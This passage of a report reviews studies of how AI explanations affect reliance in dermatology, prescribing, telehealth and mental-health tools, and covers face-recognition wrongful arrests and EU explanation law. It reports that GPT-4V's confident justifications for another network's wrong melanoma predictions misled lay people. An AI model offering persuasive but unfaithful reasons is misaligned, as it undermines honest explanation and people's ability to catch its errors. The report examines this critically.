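In the first experiment, 623 adults with no medical background judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They judged each photograph twice, once with the AI's advice and once without it. The AI was right on ten of the 12 photographs for every participant.

In the second, 153 primary care physicians, with six years of practice on average, entered up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. This task was much harder because the diagnosis could be any of hundreds of skin diseases. The AI was right about 79% of the time. A group of 320 medical students also did the task.

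Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one form of advice. None of the four matches an explanation style exactly:

| Shown with the prediction | Nearest style | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's confidence only | None | It gives no reason |
| A heat map of the areas that counted | Truthful | It comes from the model, but shows where the model looked and not why that mattered |
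| Similar images with the same diagnosis | None | Images of the other diagnosis would have made it contrastive |
| Text from a language model | General or thorough | Vague text is close to general, and a list of features is closer to thorough |

The text explanation is the hardest to call truthful. One neural network made the prediction, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it. GPT-4V could describe a mole correctly, but it had no access to the network's reasons, so Miller would call its text a justification.

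### Lay people followed the text, right or wrong

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The change depended on whether the AI was right and on what came with its prediction (in percentage points):

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
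| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The forms of advice that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people more willing to follow the AI without helping them judge it. The text had the best overall results because the AI was right five times out of six.

If these effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, the persuasive text would lead to higher average accuracy than the prediction alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Either kind of advice would make lay people more accurate than they were alone only if the AI was right more than 61% to 63% of the time. So the persuasive text would give the highest average accuracy with any AI good enough to help these people at all.

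That is a reasonable argument for the text, but average accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Accuracy rose by about 11 points on ordinary moles. Since half of the images showed melanomas, the average gain implies a rise of only about 1 point on those.

The evidence that the text affected people differently is moderate. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four forms of advice. The AI's mistakes lowered accuracy significantly more with the text than with the prediction alone (p = 0.035), but each participant saw only two mistakes.

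In the preprint by Xu and colleagues, three dermatologists scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness and informativeness, and an explanation counted as low quality if its average was below 3 on either. When the AI was right, low-quality text raised lay people's accuracy by about 12 points more than low-quality heat maps did, and 9 points more than low-quality sets of similar images. MIT IMES reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, which is a broader claim than these results support. They show that poor text was more persuasive than poor pictures, not that it was more persuasive than good text, and "low quality" also covers explanations that were specific but incorrect.

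Even so, the result is a useful addition to the 2020 experiment, in which readers rated the general text lowest. People may dislike a vague explanation and still follow the advice that comes with it.

The misleading texts rarely contained made-up details. In one case, the network misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the text said that the mole's two halves didn't match. A lay person could see in the photograph that this was true and feel that they had checked the diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, the text also made people's confidence less predictive of their accuracy.

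Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. Newer models would probably describe skin more accurately, but if they are asked to justify another system's predictions, their better writing could make the wrong predictions more convincing as well as the right ones.

### Doctors had little accuracy to lose

Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 points, to about 33%. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever form of advice they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians from the AI's mistakes.

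Expertise may well have done so, but accuracy is a poor test of it here. If the physicians were right on about 11.5% of the cases that the AI got wrong, their accuracy on those cases could fall by no more than about 11.5 points. When a doctor swaps one wrong diagnosis for another because the AI suggested it, accuracy doesn't change. The lay people were right about 70% of the time, so their accuracy could fall much further.

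The physicians also rejected or downgraded a lot of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but they ranked the correct diagnosis first in only a third. Their three answers included the correct diagnosis about 60% of the time with the AI and 16% without it, so they probably listed many of its suggestions second or third. This caution limits both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice.

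The medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was also right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037).

However, this label doesn't distinguish people who followed the AI from people who were wrong without its help. Someone who ignores the AI completely and is right on 70% of cases has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of missing both of the cases that the AI gets wrong, and so of being labelled deferential. For someone who is right on only 11.5%, the chance is 78%. Less accurate people are therefore more likely to get the label even if they ignore the AI, which weakens the finding that deferential lay participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5%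 for the others).

Physicians gained most from the bare prediction and least from the text, a difference of about 8 points. MIT IMES reports this as clinicians doing best without an explanation, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Physicians' confidence was more closely correlated with their accuracy when they had the text than when they worked alone (0.49 compared with 0.08), which could help a doctor decide when to ask a specialist.

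### Seeing the advice first

Half of the participants in each experiment saw the AI's advice before their first decision, then decided again with the advice hidden. The others decided alone first and saw the advice afterwards. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy in either experiment.

Xu and colleagues still recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, because more participants were deferential when the advice came first. Among lay people, the share who were deferential rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant after adjusting for other differences. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, with the text. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weakness in doctors' resistance to bad advice. But with 153 physicians across eight conditions, each condition had about 19, so the increase amounts to roughly four people.

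Other research doesn't settle whether people should answer before seeing the AI's advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians and found only one that varied the order. In that study, clinicians did better when they saw the AI's advice first. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment, answering first didn't reduce overreliance. There is little evidence so far that asking doctors to think first makes their final decisions more accurate, though it seems sensible, if only to keep them in practice.

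### Prescriptions with four kinds of explanation

Xu and colleagues didn't test a contrastive explanation, but Naiseh and colleagues (2023) tested something close to one, a counterfactual, with 41 medical practitioners who often used decision-support software. According to YangLu's *Clinical decision support*, participants confirmed or rejected prescriptions in a mock-up of a familiar tool, where an AI that was sometimes wrong made recommendations. The recommendation came either alone or with one of four explanations: the counterfactual, a set of similar cases ("example-based"), the reasons for that particular recommendation ("local") or the model's overall logic ("global").

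The counterfactual explanation is the closest to a contrastive one. A global explanation, like a general one, doesn't refer to the individual patient, but it can be long and technical. Local and example-based explanations could each be truthful or untruthful, and brief or thorough.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), a review of ten studies, reports that practitioners found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than the other two kinds of explanation. Theory predicts this advantage for contrastive explanations. The kind of explanation made no difference to how competent practitioners thought the AI was. Explanations made them readier to accept its recommendations but didn't help them identify the wrong ones.

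The same team had earlier interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists about how they used explanations in cancer prescribing. Some skipped explanations because they were in a hurry or already knew what they covered. Others misunderstood them, or read them only to confirm what they already thought. In the 2023 study, practitioners said they skipped long and repetitive explanations, and several were reluctant to use the tool at all because of the effort involved. This is a serious problem for thorough explanations, because these practitioners regularly used such software and would have less time in a busy clinic than in a study.

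The team suggests remedies such as asking clinicians to confirm a decision before it takes effect and showing them recommendations that challenge their usual practice. Both would slow clinicians down. This may be why the remedies could work, but a clinic might not want the delay.

### Sore throats over the telephone camera

Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, also tested explanations that used examples, including contrasting ones. They asked 121 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to decide from a photograph and a list of symptoms whether a patient had strep throat, a bacterial infection treated with antibiotics.

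For the first four patients, participants used the Modified Centor Score, a standard checklist based on age and symptoms. For the next four, they saw predictions from a mock AI, along with either accuracy figures for the AI, a chart of how much signs such as redness and pus counted toward each prediction, or four past cases (two similar ones with the same diagnosis and two with the opposite diagnosis).

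| Support | Strep cases identified | Other cases identified | Average trust (1–7) | Tests advised for patients without strep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 10% | 75% | 4.95 | 30% |
| AI with accuracy figures | 62% | 77% | 4.65 | 45% |
| AI with chart of signs | 60% | 65% | 4.62 | 51% |
| AI with past cases | 62% | 90% | 4.82 | 40% |

The jump from 10% to about 60% greatly overstates the AI's advantage. The Centor score gave patients with strep an 11% to 17% probability of having it. A clinician who reads "15%" and predicts that the patient doesn't have strep has understood the figure correctly, but the study counted this as an error. The AI labelled each case positive or negative and was always right. The two sets of patients were also different, and the checklist always came first.

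Comparing the three versions of the AI is more informative. People who saw past cases identified more of the patients without strep than people who saw the chart (p = 0.001), and agreed with the AI more often overall (76% vs. 63%). The cases with the opposite diagnosis may have helped by giving them something to compare. But because the AI never made a mistake, the higher score could reflect either better judgement or a greater tendency to follow the AI. Similar images also raised accuracy among Xu's lay participants when the AI was right, but lowered it when the AI was wrong.

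The experiment shows that trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. Participants agreed with the AI more than with the checklist, yet trusted it significantly less when it came with the accuracy figures or the chart. Participants in these two groups also sent more patients without strep for a test. This caution was sensible with an unfamiliar tool, but unnecessary tests would reduce the benefit of remote diagnosis.

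### One good reason for a dermatologist

Specialists may be able to use explanations that others can't. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 magnified images of moles and melanomas. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the AI's prediction. In a later phase, they saw the same images with an explanation that named a feature dermatologists use in diagnosis and marked where it appeared.

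Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), which is a little under half an extra image classified correctly per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because everyone saw the explanations in the second phase, the improvement may have come partly from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues think this is unlikely, citing research in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before.

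The same group's earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses but did not significantly improve accuracy. One difference between the studies is that the earlier one showed every feature the AI had detected, including those with low confidence, while the 2025 study showed only the feature with the highest confidence.

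This is mild evidence for short explanations over thorough ones. A single feature takes less time to check, and the feature the AI is most confident about is more likely to be correct. But the newer AI was also more accurate, and participants in the earlier study had to report their confidence and trust after each image, which may have distracted them. No experiment has yet compared showing one feature with showing all of them.

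Chanda and colleagues also tracked where the dermatologists looked. On average, their eyes stopped at about 17 points when they agreed with the explained prediction and at about 23 when they disagreed. This fits Spillner and colleagues' finding that people take longer to decide when the AI disagrees with them. When the AI was wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the two phases, so the study doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone catch its mistakes.

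### A familiar disease and an unfamiliar one

Users' knowledge of the disease can matter as much as their training. Woodcock and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, showed 750 healthy people a video of a chatbot that asks about symptoms and gives a diagnosis. Some saw it diagnose migraine, and others saw it diagnose temporal arteritis, a much rarer inflammation of arteries in the head. The chatbot gave no explanation or one of three kinds: the influence of the user's answers ("input influence"), an appeal to other people's experience ("social proof"), or a counterfactual.

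The kind of explanation made no clear difference to trust for migraine (p = 0.65), but there was weak evidence of a difference for temporal arteritis (p = 0.09). Woodcock and colleagues suggest that people who already know about a disease need an explanation less, while people who have never heard of it depend on the chatbot for information.

This is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. The disease had a clearer effect on trust. Trust differed significantly between diseases among people who saw input influence or social proof, but also among people who saw no explanation (p = 0.006), so much of the effect probably had nothing to do with explanations. People may find a diagnosis easier to believe when they have heard of the disease.

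The result still suggests that findings about explanation styles from a single disease may not apply to others. The 2020 experiment used breast cancer, which almost everyone has heard of and many people fear. If the same four texts had explained a rare blood disorder, readers might have rated them quite differently. Woodcock and colleagues recommend explanations that rule out the other diseases a user may have in mind. These would be contrastive explanations, with the user's own alternatives as the foils.

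### Who benefits from expertise

Jackson and colleagues' review suggests that it may not be enough to let experts judge explanations for themselves and give lay people simpler or safer ones. Among studies that compared how much AI helped clinicians with different levels of expertise, nine found about the same benefit for experts and non-experts, six found that non-experts benefited more, and two found that experts did.

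Jackson and colleagues argue that the benefit depends on how accurate the clinician is compared with the AI. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. A trainee who is right 50% of the time could become much more accurate by following it, while a specialist who is right 90% of the time is more likely to become less accurate. Experts trusted AI less in four of five studies, and in two studies they were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

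In one study in the review, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was unsure of its answer. In another, the experts who found explanations useful did worse with them. In Chanda's study, dermatologists gained about as much from explanations regardless of their years of experience, although the earlier melanoma study had found larger gains among those who used the diagnostic technique more.

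Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and others with 223 physicians who read X-rays, with or without marks showing what the advice referred to. The marks made internists and emergency doctors more accurate (p = 0.042) but had no clear effect on radiologists (p = 0.12). These results don't establish that only non-specialists need the marks, because a p-value below 0.05 in one group and above it in the other doesn't show that the two groups responded differently.

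"Expert" also means different things in different studies. Xu's physicians had more expertise than medical students but less than dermatologists. Written explanations misled the doctors in Kayser and colleagues' X-ray experiment despite their medical training. A doctor working outside their own specialty may need much the same protection from misleading explanations as a well-informed patient.

### Counting studies of trust

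Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed studies of whether explanations increase clinicians' trust in AI. Of the 778 articles they screened, 10 qualified. Five found an increase in trust, three found no effect or reached no clear result, and two found that explanations could either raise or lower trust.

A count like this weights every study equally, although one of the ten surveyed 295 physicians and another had two. The studies also measured trust differently. Some researchers asked clinicians whether explanations had increased their trust, another group treated radiologists' confidence as a sign of trust, and others relied on interviews. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten. We can therefore learn little from "five out of ten" about how often explanations increase trust, or by how much.

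Jackson and colleagues applied a stricter rule, excluding studies with fewer than 30 participants. Thirteen of their 45 studies tested whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. Of the ten studies that measured attitudes such as trust, four found an increase, three a decrease and three no effect. According to the review's abstract, explanations increased clinicians' trust, but these counts barely support that. Some of the decreases were desirable, because in two studies trust fell when the AI was explaining incorrect advice.

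The count could be mixed even if explanations always helped. If each study had a 40% chance of detecting the benefit, we would expect about five of the 13 to report an improvement and the other eight to report no effect. But two studies found harm, and an explanation that helps would very rarely produce a significant result in the opposite direction, so the effect of explanations probably does vary between studies.

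### Averaging different things

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which combines the sizes of effects rather than just counting studies. It covers more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, in medicine and other fields. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

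Xu's results fit this pattern. With the AI's help, lay people were right on 75.8% of images, but the AI was right on 83.3%. Even with the text, which helped most, they scored several points lower than if they had copied every answer. The gap was much larger for the physicians. A review would count both experiments as successes if it compared people with and without AI, but as failures if it compared people using AI with the AI alone.

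The average in a meta-analysis also depends on how accurate the AI was in each experiment. Xu's figures for lay people show how much this could matter. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, if the effects of right and wrong advice stayed the same but the AI were right more or less often:

| AI right on | Prediction and confidence | Prediction and text |
|---|---|---|
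| 90% of images | +6.3 | +10.0 |
| 60% of images | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 40% of images | −5.3 | −7.3 |

Three research teams could test the same text on people who respond to it in the same way, yet one would report that it helps, one that it makes no difference and one that it does harm. The average of these results would describe none of them. In practice, people would probably follow a poor AI less once they noticed its errors, but participants in many experiments never find out which answers were wrong.

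Pooling works best when the thing being compared means the same in every study. The correctness of advice meets this condition, and Jackson and colleagues found that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. The meaning of "explanation" varies much more. Jackson and colleagues counted anything that researchers had described as a way to explain, support or clarify the AI's decisions. Even among 26 papers on AI for skin cancer, *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found that 17 used explanations based on images and eight used text in terms familiar to dermatologists.

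The outcomes that studies measure vary just as much. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed 73 papers that tested explanations on users and found 30 components of what makes an explanation meaningful to them. It also reports that researchers haven't agreed on what to evaluate or how. Two studies of the same explanation may therefore have no outcome in common, in which case their results can't be averaged.

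None of these reviews sorts its studies by the four styles, and the labels in the original papers would make that difficult. A "local" explanation may be one sentence or a chart of 20 factors. "Example-based" covers both Xu's similar images, which all had the predicted diagnosis, and Gomez's past cases, half of which had the opposite diagnosis. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which local explanations worked better than global ones, one measuring performance and the other agreement with the AI. This suggests that clinicians benefit from explanations about the individual patient, but two studies that measured different outcomes are hardly enough to rule out general explanations.

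Displaying the AI's confidence has received even less attention in medicine. Only two of the 45 studies tested it. In one, showing clinicians the AI's certainty made them more accurate overall but less accurate when the AI was highly certain, perhaps because they stopped checking its answers.

A more useful review would classify explanations by features such as whether they named an alternative, mentioned the individual patient or came from the model that made the prediction. It would also need separate results for right and wrong advice, as in Xu's experiments, but only 13 of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review analysed the two separately.

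## Records of real use: police face matching, clinics and the courts

Researchers running an experiment know which advice is wrong, but in real use a mistake usually comes to light only if it harms someone who can prove it. Some of the best-documented examples come from police face recognition, because a wrongful arrest leaves behind reports, photographs and lawsuits.

### From a camera still to a suspect

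A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. Software compares it with a database of mugshots or driving-licence photographs and lists the most similar faces, each with a similarity score. An examiner looks through the list and may send one candidate to the detective as a lead.

If the police ask for the 20 best candidates, they get 20 names even when the culprit isn't in the database. They can instead set a threshold, a minimum score for inclusion, but in a large database strangers can still pass it. Suppose the database holds photographs of 10 million people and only one stranger in a million would score above the threshold. About ten strangers will be on the list whether or not the culprit is. A threshold that only one stranger in 10 million would pass would leave about one, but it would also exclude more culprits, especially when the picture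 is blurred. The top candidate is the best match among millions, so a high score is much weaker evidence of identity than it seems.

### Three arrests

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The New York Times reported that year that a state police examiner had searched a database of 49 million photographs with a still from the shop's video. The software would have shown the examiner rows of candidates with scores. The detectives received a report that named Williams and warned in bold capitals that it was not a positive identification or grounds for arrest. According to Williams's lawyers, the matching photograph came from an expired driving licence and had ranked only ninth. A security contractor who had seen the thief only on video then picked Williams from a police line-up of six photographs.

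Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023. A face-matching search had returned her 2015 mugshot, and the victim picked it from a line-up. Detroit's police chief blamed poor investigative work, not the software.

In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams (no relation) in April 2025 after a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. The New York Times reported that the face matching software had returned six possible matches and that the woman had identified Williams from a set of photographs. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and phone location data put him about 12 miles away at the time. Prosecutors dropped all three cases.

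These cases strongly suggest that police gave a match more weight than it deserved. They don't show that anyone misread a similarity score, because the detectives in Robert Williams's case apparently worked from a report about one candidate rather than the ranked list. Seeing that he ranked ninth might have made them more cautious. The warning on the report was true and prominent, but it didn't prevent the arrest.

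The line-ups may have misled the detectives more than the software did. Because the software had selected the suspect for looking like the culprit, a witness who compares that face with five others will often choose it even if the person is innocent. The choice then looks like independent confirmation of the match, though it depends on the same resemblance. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone or hold a line-up based on a face match alone.

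Police officers' own words provide more direct evidence of over-reading. Washington Post reporters examined records from 23 police departments and reported in January 2025 that 15 had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. One police report called an unconfirmed result a "100% match", which suggests that the officer either mistook similarity for certainty or wanted a judge to do so.

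None of this shows how often face recognition leads to wrongful arrests. Ten known cases would be 1% of 1,000 arrests but only 0.01% of 100,000, and many police forces don't publish the total. The known cases are also unrepresentative, because they involve people who could prove their innocence and found interested lawyers or reporters. An innocent person without an alibi might plead guilty and never be counted. Police also have reason to publicise the searches that solved a crime.

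These records also lack a comparison group. Witnesses picked innocent people out of line-ups long before face recognition existed, so we would need to know how often similar investigations go wrong without it. Laboratory studies of face-matching labels partly fill this gap by showing that a label alone can make people more inclined to see a match.

### Psychologists reading a picture of uncertainty

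In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they used a prototype on four invented patients. The prototype used patients' questionnaires to give a probability for each of four treatments, which were for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia.

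The software displayed the model's uncertainty as well as its confidence. It ran the model 100 times for each patient, randomly switching off a small part of the model each time, and drew the 100 results as a "violin plot", a shape along a scale from 0 to 100% that is widest where most of the results fall. The shape's position showed the model's confidence, and its spread showed how much the results varied.

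The researchers had defined both terms for the psychologists, who still often confused them, but Kelly and colleagues conclude that the psychologists understood the concepts. The comments partly support this conclusion. One psychologist correctly described a wide shape between 20% and 40% as a sign that the model was unsure. Another said that overlap between the shapes mattered more than the probabilities, and would send cases with overlap to the team for review. But a third, who looked for "the round bit", wasn't sure whether a particular shape counted as wide.

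Someone who reads the plot correctly still can't tell whether the model is calibrated. All 100 runs could give about 70% for depression even if depression is the right choice for only half of such patients. The psychologists saw no figures for accuracy or calibration, and several said they would want evidence of the tool's validity.

The psychologists judged the tool mainly by whether it agreed with them. One trusted it more because it did, but added that both of them might be wrong. The developers had trained the model on treatments that the clinic's psychologists had chosen, so agreement shows that it learned to imitate them, but not that the treatments it recommends help patients.

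The explanations did help in one case. A patient with a fear of bridges had low scores on the questionnaires the psychologists usually relied on. The tool recommended treatment for a specific phobia, mainly because the patient had answered "yes" when asked about having one. Several psychologists had overlooked that answer. The explanation led them to a fact they could check in the patient's record, which is more useful than a general reason to believe the advice.

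Users could also select any of the four treatments and see which answers counted for and against it. This came close to letting them choose their own foil, but the explanation wasn't quite contrastive because it assessed one treatment at a time instead of comparing two. Still, a psychologist who favoured social phobia could see why the model gave it a low probability.

One psychologist adopted the tool's recommendation early on, while still undecided whether a patient's main problem was depression or social anxiety. This was reliance but not necessarily overreliance, because either answer was defensible.

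### Explanations for disagreements

In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) asked 16 HIV clinicians in South Carolina when they would want an explanation. The clinicians, who included doctors, pharmacists and social workers, tried a mock-up that showed the risk that a patient's treatment would stop controlling the virus and listed the factors behind the prediction.

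One clinician would open the explanation only if the tool's risk level differed from their own estimate, as Spillner and colleagues' results had suggested people would. One of the Danish psychologists would trust the tool when it was certain and spend longer on the patient when it was not. The psychologist would miss mistakes the tool made with certainty, and the first clinician would miss mistakes they shared with the tool.

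The clinicians also disagreed about how much an explanation should contain. The one who would open an explanation only for disagreements did not care how much weight each factor got. Another wanted the risk broken down, for example a 67% chance of failure, with 20 points from drug use, 15 from missed medication and 15 from homelessness. With such figures, this clinician might ask a social worker to find the patient housing.

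Finding a homeless patient somewhere to live is a good idea anyway, but readers could easily misread the breakdown as meaning that housing would cut the risk from 67% to 52%. The figures would show only how much each factor influenced the prediction. Homeless patients may differ from others in many ways that also affect their treatment, so the real benefit of housing could be larger or much smaller.

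Several clinicians cared less about reasons than about what to do next. One said that a risk assessment was unnecessary because the patient's viral load (the amount of virus in the blood) already showed the risk. Larasati's lay interviewees had also cared more about the next step than about how the system worked.

In the survey that followed, clinicians gave the mock-up 4.33 out of 5 for being easy to use and learn, but just under 4 for its explanations. Some of the complaints were about basic presentation, because the graphs numbered the patient's visits without giving dates and the list of factors was raw software output. The study therefore provides little evidence of how clinicians would respond to a well-written explanation. Wu and colleagues also set the risk levels by hand for demonstration, so accepting them showed neither good nor bad judgement.

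### Thorough alerts, on a quiet day

Clinicians in emergency and intensive care also asked for detail, even though they have little time to read. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 of these clinicians at a hospital group in Atlanta. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI reaches its outputs increases their trust.

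The researchers interviewed 11 clinicians and showed them mock alerts that suggested a different intravenous fluid for a patient with an infection. Seven preferred a thorough explanation with a link to the supporting study over a short recommendation. Two wanted a short message with a link. One nurse wanted a short version for clinical work and would open the studies "when I actually have time".

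This is weak evidence for thorough explanations. The alerts differed in several ways at once, everyone saw them in the same order, and nobody had a patient waiting. The link also led to evidence about the treatment, so it justified the treatment rather than explaining how the algorithm had picked out the patient.

The clinicians wanted transparency, but eight of the 11 preferred an alert that didn't mention AI. Some were tired of the term, and one nurse thought seeing it on every recommendation could cause distrust. A hospital that followed this preference would withhold a basic fact about where the advice came from.

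General attitudes were also a poor guide to particular decisions. In the survey, 75% of clinicians said they would trust AI for a stable patient, compared with 44% for a critically ill one. But five clinicians (doctors and advanced practice providers) whom the researchers took through an imaginary case of septic shock were more open to AI for the complicated later decisions than for routine first steps. Five people are too few to overturn a survey of 57, but a general question about trusting AI with very sick patients may be too vague to predict what clinicians do.

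What clinicians said in the three studies needs to be kept apart from the little that researchers saw them do:

| Study | What clinicians said they wanted | What researchers saw them do |
|---|---|---|
| Danish psychologists | Evidence of validity, patients' own written comments | Relied mainly on the violin plots, found an overlooked answer, and in one case adopted the tool's choice while undecided |
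| HIV clinicians | Explanations when they disagree, and help with the next step | Looked first for the blood results they normally use |
| Acute care clinicians | Transparency, links to evidence | Chose between mock alerts |

None of these clinicians treated a real patient with the tool's help, and none of the studies counted how often they followed wrong advice. Darla and colleagues say that they measured perceived acceptability, not actual use. Clinicians who volunteer for such research may also be more interested in AI than their colleagues. The interviews are useful for finding out how people can misread a display, but a clinician who says an explanation would increase their trust is only predicting their own behaviour.

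### What a refused customer can ask for

The law is concerned with explanations for the person affected by the decision. The customer in the Austrian phone-contract case, known as CK, won an order for an explanation in October 2019. Dun & Bradstreet, which had assessed her credit, gave her no further information, and her attempt to enforce the order led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). European data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the judges had to decide what that phrase means.

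An expert appointed by the Viennese court had recommended giving CK something close to a thorough explanation. It would include the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges of data that were given the same value. She would also get a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check the company's account.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither the bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company must give an explanation that the customer can understand, even if the process is complex. The explanation can still be detailed if it is clear. Dana's six-row scorecard might well pass, because an ordinary reader can follow it.

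The judges said the Viennese court could find a contrast sufficient in CK's case, but they didn't require one or say that it would always be enough. For Dana, "At 30% or less, this application would have passed" is one such contrast. It probably falls short on its own because it leaves out the other five factors. A set of contrasts, one for each important factor, would come closer to being sufficient.

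Truthfulness is the strictest requirement of the three, and CK's case shows why. The company had told her that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit. Yet the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't afford the contract. If the Viennese court confirms this, the company must explain how it reached the actual result and why that result differs from what it told her. CK could tell that something was wrong because the company's account contradicted the refusal, and a false explanation that fitted the refusal would have been much harder to notice.

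The Court also ruled that a company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. This fits the experiments' findings on faithfulness, since an outside body with access to the system can check things that a customer can't.

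The right is meant to let people contest automated decisions, but the judgment is not evidence that explanations achieve this. CK litigated for more than five years to establish what she was entitled to. Most people who are refused a cheap phone contract would give up long before that, so we can learn little from court records about how ordinary customers understand the explanations they receive.

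### Article 86 and decisions made by people

The right in CK's case applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court reads this condition broadly. A credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to accept a customer. If a loan officer really weighs the advice on Dana, the decision would probably fall outside the rule.

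Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is a better fit for decision support because it can apply even when a person makes the final choice. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

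A lender could therefore have to tell Dana why the application failed and what part the score played in the decision. None of the four explanation styles covers the score's part in the decision. Even a truthful account of the score would leave out whether the officer had considered anything else.

It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the right's original starting date. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act. These include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For the kinds of system Article 86 covers, such as those used in employment and access to essential services, these rules now start on 2 December 2027.

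Article 86 is in a different chapter from the delayed rules, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says that the amendments change only the dates they specifically address. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But it applies only if the system is high-risk, and a lender could argue that no system has that status until the classification rules apply. A person refused a loan before December 2027 may therefore have a right that is difficult to enforce.
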